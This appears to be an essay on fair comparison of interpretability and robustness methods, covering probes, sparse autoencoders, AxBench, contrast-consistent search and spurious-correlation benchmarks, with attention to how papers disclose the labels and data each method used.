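A linear probe is a classifier fitted to labelled activations. Given an activation vector h, it estimates the probability that the concept is present as

p(h) = sigmoid(w·h + b)

where training sets the weights w and the number b. The difference of means uses the same labels in a simpler way. A researcher collects activations from contrasting prompts, such as true and false statements, and subtracts one average from the other:

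w = (average h with the concept) − (average h without it)

Either way, w is a direction in the space of activations. Researchers detect the concept in a new text by measuring how far the model's activations on that text lie along w. They steer the model by adding a multiple of w to its activations while it generates text, which should make the concept more prominent in the output.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands of directions at once from unlabelled text. It computes

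z = s(W_enc h + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

where s sets small values to zero. Training brings the reconstruction ĥ close to h while keeping most entries of z at zero. Each entry of z is a feature, which ideally responds to a single concept. But the features have no names, so someone has to find the one for truthfulness. Usually another language model looks at texts where a feature is active and writes a description of it. Labels can guide the choice instead, and then the SAE has the same external information as a probe.

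### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared labelled and unlabelled methods on 500 concepts, using two layers in each of two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from published descriptions of SAE features. Each concept had 144 labelled training examples, made up of 72 texts that a larger language model wrote to express the concept and 72 ordinary texts.

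The detection test measures AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept gets a higher score than a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5. In the steering test, the model responds to general instructions while each method is used to steer its answers toward the concept. A judge model gives each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

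The table shows results for most of the methods, averaged over models and layers. LoRA fine-tunes a small set of added weights. ReFT-r1, a new method by Wu and colleagues, learns one direction for both tests. PCA finds the direction in which activations vary most.

| Method | Information about the concept | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Its description | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | 72 positive examples | – | 0.615 |
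| ReFT-r1 | Labelled examples | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 144 labelled examples | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | Description of the feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE-A | 144 labelled examples, to pick the feature | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| PCA | 72 positive examples | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 144 labelled examples | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Bag of words | 144 labelled examples | 0.914 | – |

SAE and SAE-A use the same autoencoder, but SAE uses the feature that the concept's description came from, while SAE-A uses the feature with the highest AUROC on the training examples. Choosing the feature by AUROC raises the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, which closes 90% of the gap to the difference of means. Most of the SAE's apparent weakness at detection comes from how the feature was chosen, which a table without the SAE-A row would not show. As in model selection on validation labels, labels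 can improve results substantially even when they are used only to make a choice.

Wrong descriptions probably help explain the low score without labels. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found a feature that recognized Italian examples with an AUROC of 0.989, although its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors" (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025). If AxBench included such a feature, it would test the feature on texts about researchers, and the feature would fail. Wu and colleagues agree that the poor SAE results are partly due to the limits of automatic descriptions.

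The labels did not help with steering, where SAE-A scored slightly lower than SAE. The contrast between detection and steering was even bigger for the linear probe, which had nearly the best detection score but a lower steering score than the SAE without labels. A direction that separates two sets of texts well may have little effect on what the model writes. LoRA and ReFT-r1 are much better suited to steering because they learn from the same texts by training the model to produce them.

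The bag-of-words classifier detects concepts almost as well as SAE-A, even though it only counts words and uses none of the model's internal activations. Wu and colleagues attribute this to statistical patterns in machine-written text. One likely source is that the larger model wrote the positive training examples, while the model under study wrote the negative ones. PCA is usually considered unsupervised, but it used label information here because Wu and colleagues applied it only to positive examples. They found no significant difference when they used all the examples.

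### Tags from people instead of automatic descriptions

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench was unfair to SAEs. They matched SAE features in Gemma-2-9B to the tags users put on posts in eleven Stack Exchange forums. A feature matches the tag "baseball" well if it is often active in posts with that tag and rarely in others. They discarded rare tags and any features that had little effect on the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches. With tags from several forums, the SAE's steering scores were close to LoRA's score in AxBench, but below prompting's.

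This is good evidence that better labels make SAE features more useful for steering. It doesn't show that SAEs perform as well as LoRA, because LoRA's score comes from the AxBench concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen tested the SAE on concepts it was already known to represent well. Prompting also scored higher on their concepts than on those in AxBench, so theirs were probably easier. Running LoRA on the same tags would give a fair comparison.

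Jørgensen and Hansen also say that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, whereas they chose a strength for each feature. But Wu and colleagues report in the AxBench paper that they chose a strength for each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen did use more instructions to choose each strength, 15 compared with Wu and colleagues' five.

A practical comparison of steering methods should include prompting, because anyone who can steer a model can also prompt it. Prompting can seem an unfair baseline because it benefits from the developers' earlier work training the model to follow instructions.

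### Probes and sparse autoencoders with the same labels

Kantamneni and colleagues trained SAE probes and ordinary probes on the same labels for 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. The ordinary probes used the last token's activations. For the SAE probes, an SAE first converted these activations into features. The researchers then used the training labels to pick the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the classes, and fitted a logistic regression to them.

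With so many SAEs and settings to try, one of them could easily beat the baselines on a test set by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore imagined a practitioner who, for each task, picks whichever of five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks, has the best validation AUROC, and records its test AUROC. They then added SAE probes to the options and repeated this. They call this a "quiver of arrows" test, because it measures whether adding another method, or arrow, helps. With up to 1,024 training examples per task, the practitioner picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUROC fell slightly.

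Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE features are more useful when labels are scarce or unreliable. Adding SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement on average in tests with as few as two training examples or class ratios as skewed as 5 to 95. In two other experiments, they flipped up to half of the training labels or changed the language or wording of the test texts. The validation data in these two experiments no longer resembled the test data, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and logistic regression did better on average. One SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French.

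Methods given the same labels can still use different parts of the text, which makes a comparison unfair. The SAE probes won 2.2% of the time when both they and the ordinary probes used only the last token, and 19.6% of the time when the SAE probes alone used features from all tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues then added an ordinary probe that learns how much weight to give each token, and the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%.

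A weak baseline may also explain why an earlier study found a small advantage for SAE probes. The baseline used all the tokens, but it combined their activations by taking the highest value in each position of the activation vector, which works for SAE features but poorly for raw activations.

Tests with labels are also useful for comparing SAEs with each other. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six measures of SAE quality and found a version of this 113-task probing test to be the most reliable. Repeating the test with different random seeds changed the scores by only about 0.2%, but it still separated close variants of one SAE design poorly. Chanin attributes the test's reliability to its many tasks and carefully fitted probes, so labels alone do not explain it.

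### Removing a cue by human judgement

Labels cannot separate a concept from a spurious attribute if the two always occur together. Marks, Rager and colleagues created this situation in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) with short professional biographies. In their training set, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier could learn gender instead of profession. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

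Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on the activations of a small language model.
2. Find the SAE features that most affect its predictions. There were 67 of them.
3. Have a person inspect each feature and remove those that seem irrelevant to the task. The person removed 55.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the original data without those features.

The results table lists SHIFT beside reference methods that used labels from balanced data. The "feature skyline" removes the 55 features that most affect gender prediction, and the "neuron skyline" does the same with individual neurons. The "oracle" is trained on profession labels from balanced data. Concept bottleneck probing classifies a text by how similar its activations are to those for a set of concepts. Gender accuracy near 50% means the classifier's output reveals almost nothing about gender.

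| Method | Information beyond the training set | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | None | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | A set of concepts | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | Judgements of 67 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | Judgements of 67 features | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
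| Neuron skyline | Gender labels, balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Feature skyline | Gender labels, balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Oracle | Profession labels, balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The names of the reference rows show that they are not directly comparable with SHIFT, but the rows still help readers judge its scores. With retraining, SHIFT is 2.9 points below the oracle on the worst group. The feature skyline is not a true upper limit, since SHIFT without retraining beats it by 13.1 points. Choosing 55 features by a fixed rule that used the gender labels worked less well than relying on a person's judgement without them.

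SHIFT used no additional labelled biographies, but it did use external information. The training data fit "professor or nurse" and "man or woman" equally well, much like the two worlds of Lin and colleagues, so a person who knew which was intended made the choice. That person also used unlabelled text from another source to interpret the features. Marks and colleagues disclose all this, but their table doesn't show how many balanced labels a simple method such as DFR would need to reach 89.0%. Without that number, a reader can't tell whether 67 judgements take less work than labelling.

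An automatic version of this test has worked badly as a benchmark. It replaces the person with a rule that removes the features most associated with the spurious attribute. Chanin found that when the rule removed 500 features, scores fell as the SAE received more training. On synthetic data with known true features, worse SAEs scored higher when many features were removed. Chanin recommends against using the benchmark. SHIFT itself depends on human judgement, which the benchmark leaves out, so these results are not evidence against it.

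### Contrast pairs as supervision

Some methods for finding truthfulness use no true-or-false labels in training but still depend on pairs of statements. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced the best-known one, contrast-consistent search (CCS). A contrast pair consists of one question with two answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". CCS first subtracts the average activation of all "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and does the same for "No". This is meant to remove the difference between the words themselves. It then trains a probe p to minimize

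(1/n) Σᵢ { [p(xᵢ⁺) − (1 − p(xᵢ⁻))]² + min(p(xᵢ⁺), p(xᵢ⁻))² }

where xᵢ⁺ and xᵢ⁻ are the "Yes" and "No" versions of question i. The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second pushes one of them towards zero.

A contrast pair supplies the information that exactly one of two statements is true, but not which one. Someone has to know enough about the questions to write two mutually exclusive answers. Contrast pairs mark a difference that the method should find, unlike invariance pairs in image classification, which mark one that a model should ignore. Most of the performance of contrast-consistent search (CCS) also seems to come from the pairs. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) report in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the results of Burns and colleagues imply that applying PCA to the differences within pairs is about 97–98% as effective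 as CCS.

Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can reduce the CCS loss to zero by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, not just truth. For example, let h(q) = 1 if question q mentions a dog and 0 otherwise. A probe with p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q) makes both terms of the loss zero for every question. The proof shows only that such a probe exists, so they also ran experiments. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews, accuracy at judging the reviews fell to about 50%, and many CCS probes learned to tell the two words apart perfectly. When the prompts included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the same weakness, that the most prominent difference remaining after normalization need not be knowledge.

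Burns and colleagues also used labels in the original CCS experiments to balance each dataset so that both answers were correct equally often. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* explains why this balance matters. Suppose true statements have a value of 1 along the truth direction and false ones −1. If "Yes" is correct for 90% of the questions, the "Yes" statements average 0.8 and the "No" statements −0.8. Subtracting these averages shrinks the gap between the correct and incorrect answers from 2 to 0.4 on the questions where "Yes" is correct, so a little noise can reverse it. If "Yes" is always correct, the gap disappears. In experiments on film reviews, performance dropped considerably once the balance reached 20 to 80.

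CCS also doesn't determine which end of its direction means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both options and reported the one with higher test accuracy, though they describe a way to avoid this in principle. This choice takes only one bit of information from the test labels, but with 400 test examples, it would raise the expected accuracy of random guessing from 50% to about 52%.

In the main results, averaged over five models, CCS scored 71.2%, the models' own answers 67.2% and logistic regression with labels 83.7%. Burns and colleagues left a sixth model out of the averages because it had been trained on nine of the ten datasets. The comparison with the models' own answers is fairer than it might appear, because that baseline also chose between the two given answers. It benefited from the balanced data too, since Burns and colleagues adjusted it to give each answer half the time.

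### Which baseline an unlabelled method should face

Marks and colleagues argue for judging methods on problems where no labels are available to separate two cues. For instance, examples of the two classes may come from different sources, so that the source always predicts the label. Burns and colleagues were similarly concerned with questions that people can't answer reliably. On this view, losing to a labelled probe on film reviews is weak evidence against an unlabelled method, because labels are available for film reviews and the method isn't needed there. Unlabelled methods may also find concepts that nobody thought to label. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their supervised methods need the concepts to be specified in advance.

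Kantamneni and colleagues argue that, because nobody knows which concepts a language model really uses, SAEs should be judged by how they compare with strong baselines on practical tasks. They apply this standard to discovery as well. An SAE feature led them to notice that the machine-written texts in one dataset tended to end with a full stop and the human-written ones with a space. They later ran an ordinary probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it could have revealed the same flaw. They grant that SAEs have a practical advantage because tools for describing features already exist. They also grant that an SAE can separate several cues, while a probe gives only one direction.

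The disagreement depends partly on whether results on labelled tests carry over to problems without labels. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that they do. The researchers used the labels for a hard task to evaluate every method, but only the reference methods received them for training. Unsupervised methods received unlabelled examples of the hard task, and "easy-to-hard" methods received labelled examples of a much easier one.

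They also used messier tests than usual. Adding a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points, while changing the tense of a solution usually changed it by less than 2. On political statements, nearly all the methods without hard-task labels followed political leaning more closely than factual correctness, even when the model was asked about correctness. CCS did much worse than with balanced data when every maths solution in the training data was correct, but as well or better when every solution was incorrect.

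Canavan and colleagues still used some labels to set up the unsupervised probes in these experiments. They chose the layer where CCS did best on the unmodified maths problems, and used AUROC to decide which end of each direction meant "true". A user without labels could do neither, so the scores may be somewhat higher than such a user would get.

Hiding labels during training and using them for scoring largely satisfies both sides. It reproduces the conditions that unlabelled methods are meant for, and the labelled reference rows show how much accuracy is lost. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method's failure may go unnoticed in real use, where there are no labels to check against. This makes a labelled test more important for these methods, provided it includes the distractions and imbalances likely in real use. If a paper instead recommends an SAE for a task that already has labels,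 it should show that the SAE beats a well-tuned probe trained on those labels.

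## How papers disclose the information each method used

Readers can tell which scores are comparable only if the paper states what information each method used. Papers put this in table columns, captions, row names, the main text or an appendix, so readers who look only at the scores will miss much of it.

### Columns of ticks

In their main table, LaBonte and colleagues use ticks and crosses to show whether each method uses group labels and whether it uses class labels. They explain in the caption that the group column does not count the use of group labels for model selection.

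| Method | Group labels (mark) | Class labels (mark) | Added in the caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | No | Yes | Group labels for selection |
| Class-balanced last-layer retraining | No | Yes | No group labels for selection either |
| SELF | No | No | Class labels for the training set and at least 20 held-out images, group labels for selection |
| DFR | Yes | Yes | Group labels for held-out images and for selection |
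| Group DRO | Yes | Yes | Group labels for the training set and for selection |

JTT and class-balanced last-layer retraining have the same marks, but only JTT used group labels. DFR and group DRO also have the same marks, but on CelebA, DFR retrained the last layer with about 9,900 group labels, while group DRO trained with 162,770. The cross for SELF's class labels refers only to the held-out images, since its first stage is ordinary ERM training on the labelled training set.

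Papers often describe a method as using no group labels even when group labels were used for model selection. LaBonte and colleagues write "no group annotations (other than for model selection)" in their abstract, but its last claim about SELF omits the words in brackets. A reader who remembers only that claim will think SELF needs no group labels.

Ticks also don't show how many labels a method used. Across the four standard datasets, the labelled validation set that papers often call "small" has 1,199 examples in Waterbirds, 19,867 in CelebA, 45,180 in CivilComments and 82,462 in MultiNLI. A tick for validation labels can therefore stand for nearly 70 times as many labels on one dataset as on another.

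### Blocks within a table

When a results table groups methods by the information they use, readers are less likely to confuse scores that aren't comparable. Li, Liu and Hu (2023) grouped their results this way in *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance*, which evaluates BAM, a variant of JTT. BAM gives each training example an adjustable offset, added to the network's output during the first stage. The offsets fit the hard examples in the network's place, so the first model relies more on the spurious attribute and its errors are more informative. The table below gives worst-group accuracies from the paper. BPA and GEORGE both infer groups by clustering.

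| Use of group labels | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Group subsampling | 89.1% | 85.6% |
| Training | Group DRO | 89.2% | 88.5% |
| Training | SSA | 89.0% | 89.8% |
| Tuning only | ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| Tuning only | EIIL | 78.7% | 83.3% |
| Tuning only | CnC | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Tuning only | JTT | 86.8% | 78.7% |
| Tuning only | BAM | 89.2% | 83.5% |
| None | GEORGE | 76.2% | 52.4% |
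| None | BPA | 71.4% | 82.5% |
| None | JTT | 87.1% | 75.4% |
| None | BAM | 89.1% | 80.1% |

Li and colleagues bold the best scores within each block. If they had bolded only the best score in each column, SSA would be the only winner on CelebA. The blocks show that CnC did best there among methods that used group labels only for tuning, and BPA did best among those that used none. They also make it easier to check the text, where Li and colleagues first say that BAM was the best method without group labels on all four datasets, and then that BPA was slightly better on CelebA.

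JTT and BAM appear in two blocks, so readers can see how much the tuning labels helped them. Without those labels, Li and colleagues chose the model with the smallest difference in accuracy between classes. On CelebA, JTT scored 3.3 points lower and BAM 3.4 points lower than with the labels. Their scores on Waterbirds were almost unchanged.

The blocks still don't show how many labels each method used. SSA and group DRO are both in the top block, but on Waterbirds SSA used only the 1,199 validation labels, while group DRO used those and 4,795 training labels.

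### Separate tables for each setting

Nguyen and colleagues use one table for methods that have group labels only for the validation set, and another for methods that also have them for the training set. The first table lists their method, CROIS, at 90.9% on Waterbirds and JTT at 86.7%. Both methods had the same labels available, but CROIS trained on half of them and JTT used them only for selection. Nguyen and colleagues point this out in the text, but someone who copies the table is likely to miss it because the table doesn't mark the difference and bolds the best result across all rows.

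The second table lists the share of the training set's group labels that CROIS used. With 30% of them (1,439 labels), it scored 89.6% on Waterbirds, compared with 86.0% for group DRO with all of them. CROIS also used the 1,199 validation labels for selection, so it used 44% of the group labels in the two sets combined.

Zeng and colleagues report results for the same methods in two tables, one with validation group labels and one without. The scores below are worst-group accuracies on the ordinary version of Waterbirds. DORO discards the examples with the highest loss, which may be outliers, and concentrates on the remaining high-loss examples.

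| Method | Without validation group labels | With validation group labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 60.8% | 60.8% | 0 |
| DORO | 58.9% | 66.0% | +7.2 |
| EIIL | 69.2% | 69.3% | +0.1 |
| GEORGE | 75.2% | 80.5% | +5.3 |
| GraSP | 68.5% | 72.7% | +4.2 |

This layout shows how much each method except ERM gained from the labels. ERM's scores are identical in the two tables on every dataset because Zeng and colleagues used the validation labels to retune only the other methods. The second table therefore compares ERM tuned for overall performance with methods tuned using true group labels. DORO's 5.3-point lead over ERM in that table is weak evidence that DORO is the better method, since Idrissi and colleagues found that tuning with group labels raised ERM by 15.6 points on average.

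### Rows called "oracle"

Authors use names such as "oracle", "skyline" or "upper bound" to warn readers that a row had information the other methods lacked. The name does not say what the information was, and "oracle" has meant several things:

| Paper | What the "oracle" had |
|---|---|
| *Invariant Risk Minimization* | Grey images, so that colour could not mislead it |
| Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | Model selection on data from the test environment |
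| Zeng and colleagues | True group labels in training and validation |
| Marks and colleagues | Profession labels on balanced data |

Other methods can also sometimes outscore an oracle. Group DRO is the oracle in the tables by Zeng and colleagues, yet GraSP beat it on two datasets. On a small synthetic dataset, GraSP scored 80.0% and the oracle 73.3%. All the worst-group scores on that dataset are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that the worst group had 15 test examples and that GraSP got one more of them right. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, GraSP scored 47.4% and the oracle 46.3%. Zeng and colleagues suggest that GraSP's groups may emphasize hard examples more, or that the official group labels may contain errors.

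### Distinctions made only in the text

Some papers use the related-work section to explain which labels each method used. This shows how the authors see the field, but the categories vary from paper to paper. Li and colleagues place JTT among methods with "validation group annotations only". Nguyen and colleagues place it among methods with partial group labels during training, although JTT never trains on group labels. Zeng and colleagues call it a "group-learning" method, which describes the algorithm rather than the labels it uses, but they also provide a table that marks training and validation labels separately.

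The categories can also be too broad. Li and colleagues discuss SSA and JTT together as methods that use validation labels only, and mention that SSA trains on some of those labels. Only their results table puts the two methods in different blocks.

A caveat in the text can also disappear between versions. The preprint on Invariance Pair Guidance included a warning about unequal information that a later version omitted. A table column is probably safer, since readers would be more likely to notice its removal.

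### Copied scores

Rerunning every earlier method is expensive, so authors often copy scores from other papers. A copied score depends on the original paper's tuning, selection rule and version of the dataset, none of which usually comes with it. JTT's worst-group accuracy differs widely between papers:

| Where the score appears | Origin | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
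| Liu and colleagues | Original experiments | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Copied | 86.7% | 88.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| LaBonte and colleagues | Copied, probably from Idrissi and colleagues | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.5% | – |
| Li and colleagues | Rerun with the published code | 86.8% | 78.7% | 68.1% | 77.7% |

The 88.1% for CelebA is almost certainly a typo for 81.1%. Nguyen and colleagues list JTT's average accuracy as 88.0%, and worst-group accuracy cannot exceed the average. The error made their own method, CROIS, look worse by reducing its lead over JTT on CelebA from 7.4 points to 0.4.

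Nguyen and colleagues also list identical scores for EIIL and Learning from Failure in all eight columns of their table. Li and colleagues credit their EIIL scores to the same source but list different numbers, such as 83.3% on CelebA instead of 77.2%. Liu and colleagues reported 77.2% for Learning from Failure, so the EIIL row in Nguyen and colleagues' table is probably a duplicate of the Learning from Failure row.

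Copying a baseline's score from its original paper, instead of rerunning the baseline, can make a new method look much better than it is. On CivilComments, BAM scored 79.3%, 10 points above JTT's original score but only 1.6 points above JTT's score when rerun. The standard deviations were 2.7 and 1.7 points, so the comparison with the rerun gives little evidence that BAM is better on this dataset.

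Rerunning only some of the baselines can also distort a comparison. Li and colleagues reran JTT but copied ERM's 57.4% on CivilComments, and their table shows JTT ahead by 20.3 points. When Liu and colleagues ran both methods, the lead was 11.9 points. Rerunning ERM with the same code as JTT would show whether ERM improves too.

A dataset's name can also refer to more than one test. The original JTT and CnC papers used a version of CivilComments that keeps the identity categories separate, while LaBonte and colleagues used one that merges them into a single attribute. They therefore left the CivilComments cells for those two methods blank, which is more useful than reporting scores from a different test.

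Authors can also copy a score and mislabel the information used to obtain it, as Tsirigotis and colleagues did with two ERM scores. Li and colleagues copied the same scores and correctly marked them as tuned with group labels.

Even a careful benchmark can include a table that compares methods run under different conditions. In the July 2020 version of their paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared their own ERM results with the best published scores on four datasets. ERM won on all four, with a lead of 2 points on OfficeHome (67.5% against 65.5%). They attribute ERM's success to a larger network, stronger augmentation, careful tuning and, on Rotated MNIST, more training data, and they say that other methods might improve in the same way. In their main table, where every algorithm was run under the same conditions, Mixup scored 69.0% on OfficeHome, 1.5 points higher than ERM.

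### How often papers state the selection rule

There is little evidence on how common these faults are. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reviewed a hundred articles on domain generalization and collected published scores for more than thirty algorithms, but they do not report in their main text how many of the articles left out the rule for choosing hyperparameters.

Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022), in *MEDFAIR*, provide an actual list. Their benchmark tests algorithms that are meant to make medical-image classifiers work well for patients of every age, sex and race. To prepare it, they recorded the selection rules in 17 earlier papers on fairness, 12 of which proposed methods and five of which were benchmarks. Counting the entries in their list gives:

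| Selection rule | Papers |
|---|---|
| Not stated in the paper | 5 |
| Best worst-group score on validation data | 3 |
| Another validation score, such as overall loss | 3 |
| No single model chosen, trade-off between fairness and accuracy reported | 3 |
| Validation loss or distance from an ideal result | 1 |
| Tuned on validation data, measure not listed | 1 |
| Best test result for each measure | 1 |

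Zong and colleagues conclude that the rules differ too much to compare published results directly. They note that the five papers without a stated rule may have specified one in their code. More seriously, the paper that reported the best test result for each measure used test data for selection. Its best accuracy and best fairness may also come from different models, in which case no single model achieves both.

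The seventeen papers selected in a benchmark paper are too few to estimate a rate for the whole field, and all date from 2022 or earlier. The list does show that omissions occur in benchmarks as well as in papers that propose methods, since two of its five benchmarks did not state a rule.

Their experiments show why the omission matters. They trained ERM on ten medical datasets and compared three model-selection rules by AUC (also called AUROC). One, the overall rule, picks the model with the best overall AUC. Another, the worst-group rule, first discards any model that could be improved for one group of patients without harming another, then picks the one with the highest worst-group AUC. When the three rules were ranked by worst-group AUC, with 1 as the best, the worst-group rule had an average rank of about 1.5 and the overall rule about 2.5. This difference was statistically significant,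 and the worst-group rule did not significantly reduce overall AUC. When every algorithm used the worst-group rule, none of the ten alternatives was significantly better than ERM. A paper that used this rule for its new method and the overall rule for ERM could therefore report an improvement that comes entirely from the difference in selection rules.

Recent papers on spurious correlations use kinds of information that the older table columns do not cover. The 2025 results table by Yazdan Parast and colleagues leaves out their segmentation model and image generator. In 2026, Luo and colleagues ranked SAGE, which needs a generator, against methods without one. Bai and colleagues disclose more, but in an appendix, which is easier to overlook. These three examples do not show how common each practice is.

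### What a complete record contains

Most of these faults would be easy to spot if papers recorded five kinds of information for each method, with counts where applicable. The last column gives this information for SELF on Waterbirds, which has two crosses in the original table.

| Field | Fault it would expose | Entry for SELF on Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Labels in training | The same tick for DFR and group DRO | 4,795 class labels, plus at least 20 for held-out images; no group labels |
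| Labels in selection, and the rule | "No group labels" for methods selected with them | About 600 group labels; worst-group accuracy |
| Pairs, and how the authors made them | The missing caveat about Invariance Pair Guidance | None |
| Pretrained models and generators | A segmentation model and generator with no entry | ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet |
| Data resembling the test set | Selection on test results, or an unexplained "oracle" | 1,199 validation images with balanced backgrounds, half held out for fine-tuning and half used for selection |

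The number of labels matters because "a small validation set" can mean 1,199 labels or 82,462. Copied scores need the same record of the information used, taken from the paper that originally reported the experiment. If that paper doesn't mention a type of information, the entry should be "not stated" rather than "none", because the method may still have used it.

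## Benchmarks that separate methods by the information they use

Benchmark organizers can set rules in advance and rank entries only against others that follow the same rules, so they don't have to rely on each paper's account of what its method used. Yang and colleagues did this within one study with their three settings for group labels. An open leaderboard is harder to organize because outside teams train the models and the organizers see only what those teams submit.

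### Standard and non-standard submissions in WILDS

WILDS is a collection of ten datasets for tasks such as identifying tumours and monitoring wildlife. Most of them test a model on sources that are absent from training, such as a new hospital or camera. Its leaderboards distinguish standard submissions from non-standard ones. A benchmark for finding trees in aerial images follows the same format, and MillionTrees' *Submissions* page lists the rules:

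| Rule | Standard | Non-standard |
|---|---|---|
| Report results on at least three random seeds | Required | Required |
| Keep the test set out of training and model selection | Required | Required |
| Use only an official validation set | Required | – |
| Use the validation set only to choose hyperparameters | Required | – |
| Use no additional data, labelled or unlabelled | Required | – |
| Do not use batch statistics during evaluation | Required | – |

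The last rule prevents a form of adaptation that is easy to miss. Some networks rescale their features using averages over a batch of images. If a network computes those averages on test images, it adapts to the test hospital or camera without any labels.

The rule on validation data excludes DFR, which trains on validation images. Its developers ran it on a WILDS dataset of satellite images, where the groups are five regions of the world, and noted that their results would count as non-standard. In the worst region, ERM had an accuracy of 31.4%, group DRO 33.1%, and ERM followed by DFR 41.6%, so excluding DFR puts group DRO first.

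The rule makes sense because the validation set often comes from sources that the training set lacks, so a developer who trains on it effectively adds another hospital to the training data. But a user who has labelled images from another hospital would want to train on them, as Kirichenko and colleagues recommend. The non-standard entries are also relevant to that user.

Standard submissions can still differ in the information they use. The software described in WILDS's *Get started* guide gives every algorithm the environment labels. Group DRO trains on these labels and ERM does not, but the guide lists both as using only labelled data. The standard category makes the same information available to every entrant, which suits a user who already has the environment labels, but it does not show how much of group DRO's score comes from them.

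WILDS later added a leaderboard track for methods that use unlabelled data. Koh (2021) announced the track in *WILDS v2.0 Release*, along with 14.5 million unlabelled examples for eight of the ten datasets. The labelled data and the metrics stayed the same, so earlier scores remained comparable. Many methods that used the unlabelled data did no better than ordinary supervised training.

The new track also combines different kinds of information. For the tumour dataset, developers can download unlabelled images from the training, validation or test hospitals. Unlike additional images from the training hospitals, images from the test hospital give a model examples of the kind of data it will be tested on.

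### Six protocols for face recognition

Outside data became an issue much earlier for Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a 2007 dataset for testing whether a method can tell if two photographs show the same person. LFW started with two protocols. Under the image-restricted protocol, a method learns only from the official pairs, each labelled "same" or "different". Under the unrestricted protocol, it can also use people's names to make new pairs. For example, if photographs A, B, C and D all show George Bush and the official pairs are A–B and C–D, the names add four more matching pairs.

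Researchers soon began training on faces from elsewhere. The curators first split the image-restricted results by whether a method used outside data, then made a separate category for methods that used it only to align faces. In 2014 they replaced these categories with six protocols, which Huang and Learned-Miller (2014), in *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, define by the information each one allows:

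| Protocol | Same/different labels for LFW pairs | Names in LFW training images | Outside images, and annotations such as eye positions | Outside identity labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised | No | No | Yes | No |
| Image-restricted, no outside data | Yes | No | No | No |
| Unrestricted, no outside data | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Image-restricted, label-free outside data | Yes | No | Yes | No |
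| Unrestricted, label-free outside data | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unrestricted, labelled outside data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

LFW has no image-restricted protocol that allows labelled outside data. Someone who can bring in any number of labelled pairs from elsewhere gains little from the names in LFW, so forbidding the use of those names would be pointless.

Much of the work of separating the methods went into finding indirect sources of labels. Unlabelled video of faces counts as labelled data, because tracking a face from frame to frame produces pairs of images of the same person. Unsupervised methods are not allowed to use even the fact that about half the pairs match, because a developer could then set the threshold between "same" and "different" at the median distance between training pairs without seeing any labels. Huang and Learned-Miller therefore score unsupervised methods by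 AUROC, which needs no threshold.

Developers may have tuned general tools for describing images on outside photographs, so a strict reading of "no outside data" would exclude nearly everything. Huang and Learned-Miller allow tools not designed for faces and reserve the right to decide unclear cases.

Separating methods by the data they used clearly affected which methods could rank first. In *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, a survey of more than 50 papers, Learned-Miller, Huang and colleagues report that methods without outside data performed clearly worse, and that labelled outside data improved results dramatically in several cases. In a single ranking, the methods that used only LFW data would be far down the list, and the best of them would be hard to spot.

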